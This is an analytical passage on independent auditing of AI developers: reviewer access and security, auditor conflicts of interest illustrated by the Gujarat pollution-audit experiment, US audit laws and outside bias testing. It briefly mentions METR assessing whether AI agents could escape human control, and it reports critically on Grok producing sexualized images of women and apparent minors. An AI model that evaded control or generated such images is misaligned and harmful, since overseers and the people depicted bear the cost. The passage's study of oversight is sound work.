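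Some information is dangerous in itself, such as the details of a biology test or a way to disable monitoring. But danger and secrecy are stronger reasons to keep material from the public than from a few vetted reviewers, as METR's access to the private risk report shows.

Security is a better argument against giving material to reviewers, since every extra copy can be stolen. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near misses. A developer could reasonably hesitate to send its model weights to an organisation of METR's size.

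The reviewer can instead go to the material. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms on the developer's premises, legal agreements like those that financial auditors sign, and remote tools that let a reviewer run white-box tests without copying the weights. Brundage and colleagues would let only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise information too sensitive to share directly. That might work for routine records, but if the developer's own model writes the summary, the auditor must trust the system under review.

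In October 2026 Anthropic started giving a METR team what it calls "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive, so the company will show it to evaluators and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and its own. This access closes much of the gap for METR, but the November redactions show that a large gap can remain for everyone else.

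Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. A regulator with the full report could notice if the company had redacted something merely because it was embarrassing.

Time is harder to find. METR's study of Anthropic's research took about eleven weeks, while the company released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 seven weeks apart. If every release had to wait for a study that long, Anthropic would have to slow its releases considerably or METR would have to run several studies at once.

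Periodic reviews of the whole company would avoid this, and METR piloted them at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, which assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could escape human control. In its June progress report, METR (2026) told supporters that having deeper access had let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. It considered periodic assessments much more promising than reviews of single models at release. But a review in March cannot prevent the release of a dangerous model in April, so a company would still need some checks before each release. Brundage and colleagues note that government testers in Britain and the United States have found problems in unreleased models that developers then fixed.

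### Who sets the scope, the deadline and the publication terms

The access a reviewer needs also depends on the purpose of the review. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, treats third-party assessment as a complement to a developer's own. Outsiders can confirm an internal finding, test it with a different method, or supply expertise the company lacks. All of these help the developer make a decision, and it seems reasonable for a developer to choose the question when it is asking for advice. But a hospital or a regulator may need an answer to a question the developer would rather not ask.

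Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually give reviewers access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. They also found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

A developer that sets the scope of a review can steer it away from a fault, as in the imagined case of the scribe maker whose auditor checked only the transcription. Cotra sees a related problem with asking reviewers to verify a company's claims. Many claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have reviewers form their own hypotheses and look for evidence.

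A serious flaw is just as real if a reviewer finds it on the second day, but finding nothing in two days is much weaker evidence of safety than finding nothing in two months. A company that wants a clean report therefore benefits from a rushed review, particularly if its announcement names the reviewer but leaves out the deadline.

When a company has the right to block publication of outside reviews, even people who read every published review can be misled. Suppose ten reviewers assess a company, four of them are critical, and the company blocks two of the critical reviews. The public then sees eight reviews, two of them critical, and doesn't know that any are missing.

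Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to wording, clarity and method after feedback from the company, but reported that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear.

The terms of the November assessment were narrower. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This right prevents a company from making a heavily edited review look complete, though readers still can't see the missing evidence.

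Anthropic could still decline individual requests for information during that assessment. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the broader objection that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Withdrawing access after announcing it so publicly would embarrass Anthropic somewhat, especially since it signed a White House accord in September that commits companies to work with external auditors or evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, and a reviewer who depends on the company's permission may hesitate to ask for the most awkward documents.

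## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

A reviewer who depends on a company for income as well as access has another reason to be lenient. In most industries, a company chooses and pays its own auditor, then decides whether to rehire it the next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no market that worked differently, so they tested an alternative in an experiment in India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

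### Repeat business and the risk of exposure

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $500,000 a year from auditing an AI developer and expects the contract to last another four years. It discovers that the developer's monitoring often fails. If it reports the failure, there is a 60% chance that the developer will replace the auditor, so reporting costs it an average of $1.2 million (60% of $2 million). If it leaves the failure out and someone later finds out, it will lose $5 million in fines and business from other clients. The auditor therefore makes more money on average by leaving the failure out if the chance of being found out is below 24%.

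| Arrangement | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires, 5% chance of exposure | $1.2 million | $250,000 | Silence |
| Developer hires, 20% chance of exposure | $1.2 million | $1 million | Silence |
| Regulator assigns, 5% chance of exposure | Nothing | $250,000 | Honesty, unless the developer offers a bribe above $250,000 |
| Regulator assigns, 20% chance of exposure | Nothing | $1 million | Honesty, unless the developer offers a bribe above $1 million |

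When a regulator assigns the auditor and fixes the fee, a critical report costs the auditor nothing. But if nobody checks its work, the auditor is still cheap to bribe. Checks alone aren't enough either, because in this example a one-in-five chance of exposure is too low to outweigh the loss of the contract.

The figures are invented, and few auditors would make this calculation consciously. An auditor can keep a client without lying, by agreeing to a narrow scope or describing a failure as an area for improvement. Max Bazerman and two colleagues suggested in 1997 that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

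Companies hire their own auditors, and some may prefer one with a reputation for leniency, so concern for its reputation may not make an auditor more careful. Credit ratings give some evidence of this. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

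### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside pollution audits since 1996. The High Court ordered them after farmers sued the state for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie, which funds evaluations of development programs, supported the experiment.) An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

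The rules required auditors to have scientific degrees and to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone rechecked the results. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

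The regulator worked with Duflo and colleagues to test a different system. The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the rest continued as before. The new rules had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** Each plant had to use the auditor that the researchers drew for it.
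- **Pooled pay.** A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which was enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. They came without warning, typically ten days after the auditor.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

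Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the back-checkers to a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without telling the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates in their chimney gases. The back-checkers found that 59% were over it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with only 19% of the back-checkers' readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just below the limit, because a narrow pass looks less suspicious than a very low reading.

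Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old rules were false passes. The new rules made a false pass about 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from more honest firms joining the new scheme. The results also suggest that Bazerman's view was too pessimistic, at least for pollution auditors. The reform did not end false reporting, though. Auditors still placed 39% of their particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

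### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. J-PAL, the research network the team belongs to, gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

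The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to leave those readings uncapped, since the plants had records of violations and their other pollutants were also far above average.

Better audits led mainly the worst polluters to clean up, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The regulator's records suggest that these plants responded because they faced harsher penalties. When the regulator acted against plants more than ten times over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off their power more than 70% of the time. When it acted against plants less than 50% over, it took those steps less than 10% of the time. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor.

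The experiment tested the four parts together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn more for accuracy, which suggests the bonus helped. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

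The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012 and the High Court approved it in 2015. Since then, software has randomly assigned auditors across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL presents this as an expansion of the tested reforms, but 3ie found in 2019 that the regulator had not introduced on-site back-checks. Officials were scrutinising the auditors' reports instead. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. 3ie suspects that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been responsible.

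Gujarat has therefore kept the parts that let auditors afford to be honest and left out the part most likely to expose dishonest ones. Neither organisation reports whether auditors stayed truthful without it. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms but continued to let plants certify themselves.

AI is harder to audit than waste water. Pollutants have numerical limits, and a second team can repeat a measurement ten days later. A second auditor could similarly check whether a developer's logs cover all its AI agents, but might reasonably disagree with the first about whether a model is likely to deceive people. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while few organisations can audit a frontier developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to the same client for more than a year in complex fields, so that they have time to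 learn how the client works. The conflict of interest is likely to be similar in AI, however, because it comes from how auditors are paid.

### The White House accord

Six companies promised to hire outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. A company sets up controls to monitor its models, and an internal team checks that they work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

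The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies agreed on dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

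Audits have no completion date, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. The company also has to hire the auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. An auditor hired that early might be tempted to help write the standards, and if it did, it would be assessing its own work.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance services. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She is right about this gap, though her firm would probably benefit from stricter rules about who can do audits.

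### Illinois and California

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, is the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers. It applies to companies above the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), from 1 January 2028 each of these developers must hire an auditor every year to assess whether it has substantially complied with the act, including its duty to follow its own safety framework.

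The auditor must have demonstrated competence, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, without redactions, but can require the auditor to read it on site and forbid copying. The auditor's report has to describe any material departures from the rules, the developer's reasons for them, and the auditor's own conflicts of interest.

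These protections are useful, but they resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat before the experiment. The developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another one next year. In the example at the start of this section, the auditor's fee for the current year didn't depend on its findings either, but staying silent was still more profitable because of the later contracts. Illinois also has no equivalent of the back-checks, so an auditor who deliberately overlooks a problem will probably be exposed only if the problem comes out some other way.

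The developer also controls what others read. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive a redacted copy. If the developer removes an embarrassing passage along with its trade secrets, officials may not notice. The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so an investigator could presumably demand it later.

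California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, due by 2029, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A registry could eventually let the state remove bad auditors, which would give auditors more to lose if their bad work were exposed. But if clients still hire their own auditors, a registry does little to change the auditors' incentive to please them.

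No federal law requires these audits. The proposed FRONTIER Act will be hard to pass because Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress was deadlocked over it in late September, according to Duball.

| Measure | Who chooses the auditor | Rules on independence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Pooled fee, back-checks, pay for accuracy | Ended; the state kept the draw and a fixed fee |
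| White House accord | Developer | Auditor must be "independent", with no definition | Voluntary; hiring due by 31 December |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | No financial interest; fee not tied to result | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Depends on the audit; the state sets up a framework and registry | State standards for auditors | Signed; registry due by 2029 |
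| New York City Local Law 144 | Employer or software vendor | No financial interest; no part in building the tool | In force since 2023 |

An auditor could also take no fee. METR has said it doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the developer's permission to do its work, and donors would have to fund many more reviews if every developer needed one each year.

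### New York City's hiring audits

New York City already requires audits of some AI tools. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

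The audit mostly consists of calculating how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then dividing each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool picks 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law doesn't set a pass mark, however, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, although it might be sued under other laws.

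Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has ignored the law or is exempt from it. Some employers may not use such software, and those that do have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the software's output largely determines the decision, so an employer can conclude that its recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply.

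Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about hiring tools failed to reach the department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

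Complaints were unlikely to work well here because applicants often learn about a hiring tool from the employer's notice, so an employer that posts no notice also avoids most complaints. Illinois should have less trouble finding the companies its law covers, because there are few of them, the thresholds are numerical, and each large developer must register with the state. But officials will still have to read the audits and act on them.

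### Too few auditors, too much money, too narrow a check

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, argues that it is too early to require audits because AI has no agreed auditing standards and too few qualified auditors. Its members would have to pay for the audits, but the shortage of auditors is real. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on such laws, expects Illinois's requirements to significantly limit the choice of auditors at first. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may have no experience with formal audits or may be too close to the developers.

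This is a good reason to phase audits in, as Illinois is doing, but a weak reason to wait until standards exist. Few firms will train auditors for work that nobody has to buy. The accounting profession has begun to respond to demand. Desai describes a joint offering from the accountants' association AICPA and the company AIUC, which combines a conventional review of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Auditors can also answer some questions without new standards, such as whether a company left its bioweapon filters on.

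Letting the audited companies write the standards is risky. The six signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They know the technology well, but they would also decide how difficult their own audits should be.

Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. If a thorough audit costs $2 million, it would take 0.4% of the annual revenue of a developer that earns $500 million, the threshold in Illinois, but 40% of the revenue of an AI scribe maker that earns $5 million. Desai warns that some smaller developers couldn't afford an expensive process, which would leave gaps in the market. Exempting them would leave the same gap, and a small company's scribe can still put a wrong diagnosis in a patient's record.

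Simply making audits cheaper is dangerous, because auditors may lower their prices by skipping measurements, as they did in Gujarat. A small company could instead buy a thorough check of one important question, such as how often its scribe reverses a test result. Several hospitals that use the same scribe could also share the cost of an audit, which would make them the auditor's client instead of the maker.

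But people may treat a narrow audit as approval of the whole product. New York City's audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, not age or disability, and they don't test whether the software chooses good workers. An employer could still truthfully advertise an "independently audited" hiring tool. Desai wants audit reports to make their scope and exclusions clear. That would help people who read the reports, but many customers will see only the advertisement. Regulators could require companies to state the scope wherever they mention the audit, much as Texas made Pieces Technologies explain its error rate whenever it advertised one.

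A clean audit under Illinois's law could mislead people in a similar way, because a developer that promised little in its own framework could pass easily.

### A board to oversee the auditors

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compared audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and concluded that requiring audits would achieve little without institutions to support them. Among other measures, they proposed a board that would accredit AI auditors, set standards for them and check their work.

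The United States set up such a board for finance after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in the previous year and another $27 million for other work. In 2002 Congress restricted the other services that auditors can sell to their clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers auditors, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or ban them. Fees from listed companies and brokers pay most of the board's costs, so it doesn't depend on the auditors it inspects for funding.

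Congress let audited companies keep hiring their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. American finance therefore relies heavily on checking auditors, unlike Gujarat, which now assigns them.

There is some evidence that the checks help. The board inspects foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, but some governments have refused to let its inspectors in. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries that refused inspections may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than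 a randomized experiment, but it suggests that auditors become more willing to report bad news when someone might review their work.

A board for AI could collect a fee from each large developer, use the money to pay auditors, and assign each auditor to a developer for three years. It could check their work by having a second auditor repeat a random fifth of the tests. Illinois already plans to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law, so it has a way to collect the money. It would have to amend the law to choose the auditors. Random assignment would be difficult with only three or four qualified firms, but the board could still stop a developer from dismissing an auditor after a critical report.

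Raji and colleagues also propose a national system for reporting incidents to help decide what auditors should examine. If hospitals reported that several AI scribes were dropping words such as "null", the board could tell auditors to test for that error.

The board would need protection from the auditors too. The back-checkers in Gujarat came unannounced, but Duflo and colleagues warned that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors they check. Something similar happened in the United States, where former employees of the accounting oversight board gave the auditor KPMG confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG revised some of its paperwork before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly for this.

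## Testing by researchers and campaign groups without permission

A developer can dismiss an auditor it pays and withdraw access it has granted. It has less control over a researcher who signs up for the product like any other customer, tests it and publishes the results. Such testers are usually more independent than hired auditors, but they mostly have black-box access, so they can show that a product fails but not why. They also can't order fixes, so they depend on publicity, customers and regulators for consequences.

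### How an outside test works

A tester starts with a claim that a product's outputs could disprove, such as "this software works equally well for everyone". Testers can find such claims in advertisements or users' complaints. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts for harms from AI. The model selected about 575,000, including posts by people grieving for AI companions that companies had discontinued. When the researchers checked a sample, about 30% of the model's selections were wrong. Reddit's users are also younger and more often male and American than people in general. Testers can therefore use such posts to decide what to test, but not to estimate how common a problem is.

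The tester then builds a set of test cases with known answers, runs them through the public product, and compares error rates between groups or situations. A careful tester sends the company the results and gives it time to respond, as security researchers do when they find a flaw in software. The tester then publishes the results with the product's name, so that customers can act on them, and presses the company to fix the problems. Some months later, the tester can run the same cases again to check whether it has.

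### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that classifies faces as male or female. Some common collections of test photos contained very few dark-skinned people, so a product could score well overall while often misclassifying dark-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru instead collected photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, roughly balanced by gender and skin tone. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

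The companies received the findings in December 2017 in an anonymized version of the paper, two months before the public version named all three. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions of their products within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. *Actionable Auditing* also covered products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested. The table shows the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

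| Company | Named in 2018? | Gap in May 2017 (points) | Gap in August 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

Several details suggest that publicity caused the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when announcing their new versions. IBM released its update 66 days after the researchers sent the findings. Microsoft and Face++ took about 190 days and released theirs within a day of each other, which fits the idea that naming several rivals at once makes them compete to fix a problem. The companies couldn't have trained their software on the test photos, because the researchers hadn't shared them. However, the paper described the photos well enough for a company to assemble a similar set.

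But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse start. Buolamwini and Gebru also chose the three companies partly for their market share, and companies of that size might have fixed the problem anyway. A stronger experiment would test ten companies, publish the results for a random five, and then test all ten again. It would also leave the customers of the other five uninformed for months, so researchers might reasonably choose not to run it.

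The retest also checked the companies' claims about their own improvement. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

### Fixing what outsiders measure

In October 2019, after Amazon had been through a public test of its own, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested software from Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai on photos of 80 celebrities. The gap in accuracy at guessing gender between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.5 points for Amazon, 0.25 for Microsoft and 19.1 for Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered. Amazon's gap had been 31.4 points in the 2018 test, but that test used different photos, so the fall isn't an exact measure of its progress. Still, Amazon had lagged behind before anyone named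 it and did very well afterwards, which strengthens the case that naming companies works.

The same software did much worse at guessing people's ages, a task earlier tests had not covered. The gaps for Amazon and Microsoft were both about 29 points, and darker-skinned women again got the worst results. Guessing age is harder than guessing gender, which may explain some of the difference. But the pattern also suggests that the companies fixed the faults outsiders had measured and left similar ones alone.

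Fixing a face-recognition system can also cause new problems. To make its training data more diverse, IBM collected photos of faces from Flickr without asking the people in them. Software that recognises everyone equally well can still help the police follow people who have done nothing wrong. In June 2020, during mass protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped supplying US police, at least for a time. Those decisions went well beyond correcting error rates, and the protests probably influenced them more than the audits did.

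### Three years of public scores

Embarrassing a company once may not change its behaviour for long. The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers a longer record, because researchers from Stanford and other universities have used it to score AI developers in three years. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover what a company discloses about subjects such as training data, energy use and how it deals with misuse. The index measures openness rather than testing products, but like *Gender Shades* it relies on publicity to influence companies.

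*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers also changed the index over this period, so the scores alone don't show that companies opened up under scrutiny and then lost interest. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to write their own reports, which let a company earn points by disclosing something for the first time. In 2025 they made many of the criteria stricter and added four companies that all scored below the average. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed exactly the same.

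A fairer comparison uses the six companies that appear in all three editions. Their average rose by about seven points between 2023 and 2025, even though the criteria had become stricter. But AI21 Labs gained 41 points and Meta lost 23, so the average is weak evidence of how a typical company responds to being scored.

Some of the decline after 2024 was real. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the results, puts the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report at 74% in 2024 and 30% in 2025.

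The index seems to have changed what companies disclose about protecting their model weights. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of such protection at eleven of sixteen companies. In 2025, eight of the thirteen companies in the index described their security measures, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. The two studies covered different sets of companies, but this is direct evidence that scoring companies can lead them to disclose more.

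Differences in their customers may explain why some companies respond more than others. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to businesses. These customers have reason to ask about a model because they take on some of its risks when they build it into their own products. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14, and neither seems to have suffered much for it.

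### Counting Grok's images

On 29 December 2025 the social network X gave its users a feature for altering photos with Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner, xAI. Users could reply to a stranger's photo and tell Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. Posting the images publicly made the abuse worse, but it also let outsiders count them without xAI's help.

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on 5 January. The group had collected 20,000 images and 50,000 requests between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering them by content. Of the images, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, most of whom appeared to be women. About 2% showed someone whom a Google AI model classified as appearing to be 18 or younger. The group reported in a later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse*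 (2026), that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to someone else's post.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. The center used an OpenAI model to label the images and had people check every image of a child, according to Red Hot Cyber. About 65% of the sample was sexualized. From the sample, the center estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, including 23,000 of children, as reported in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

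With a random sample this large, chance would shift the 65% by less than one percentage point, so errors by the labelling model matter more. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only about 100 images, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) separately estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days. The center's own figure for women was similar, which gives some reassurance about its total.

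However, 3 million is not a count of victims. The center didn't assess whether people had consented to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Indicator, a publication about online deception, noticed that professional adult content creators were responsible for a sizable part of what was visible on X, and some of them were presumably advertising themselves.

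### Why Grok's restrictions came when they did

X limited the editing feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical barriers against undressing real people on 14 January, according to an Independent story carried by Newswav. It also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal. The table shows how these changes relate to the measurements and to government actions.

| January 2026 | Measurements | Official action | Changes on X |
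|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | | India gives X 72 hours to act | |
| 5 | AI Forensics publishes | | |
| 8 | | European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok | |
| 9 | | | Paying users only |
| 10–11 | | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 | | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opens an investigation | |
| 14 | | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Technical barriers |
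| 22 | Center for Countering Digital Hate and New York Times publish | | |
| 26 | | European Commission opens a formal investigation | |

The best-known figure, 3 million images, came out eight days after the main restrictions, so it can't have caused them. The count by AI Forensics came early enough to have contributed, as did one by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found that Grok was posting about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on 5 and 6 January, according to TechSpot. But journalists were already reporting on individual victims, and India had acted before either count.

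The location blocks suggest that xAI was responding to legal pressure, because a company worried only about embarrassment would have little reason to make its rules depend on local law. The bans in Indonesia and Malaysia also took users away from xAI immediately, which no report could do. The measurements may still have made officials more willing to act, but people outside those governments cannot easily tell how much.

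It is also unclear how far the restrictions reduced the abuse. When AI Forensics measured again on 13 and 14 January, the share of images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from 53% to below 10%. Most of that fall must have come before the technical barriers could have had much effect. Limiting the feature to paying users may have caused it, and the Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* suggests even basic safeguards can reduce this kind of abuse. But Indicator had predicted the craze would probably fade by itself.

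The fix was narrow, much as it had been in face recognition. Grok's own website and app continued to produce more explicit images, including full nudity, than X, where outsiders had been counting images. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding images of people who might be minors, which it reported to French regulators. Months later WIRED found sexualized videos of famous women on Grok's website, and the company removed them soon afterwards, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

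The later measurements had other uses. The New York Times article entered the record of a US House Judiciary Committee hearing on 4 February. Regulators who open an investigation in January need evidence for months afterwards, and they can compare an independent estimate with the company's own figures.

### The risks for testers

The terms of service for most AI products forbid people to get around the filters or collect outputs automatically, and a tester may have to do both. A federal court in Washington ruled in 2020 that researchers who break a website's terms to test it for discrimination don't commit a crime under the main US hacking law. The company can still close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract. Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films.

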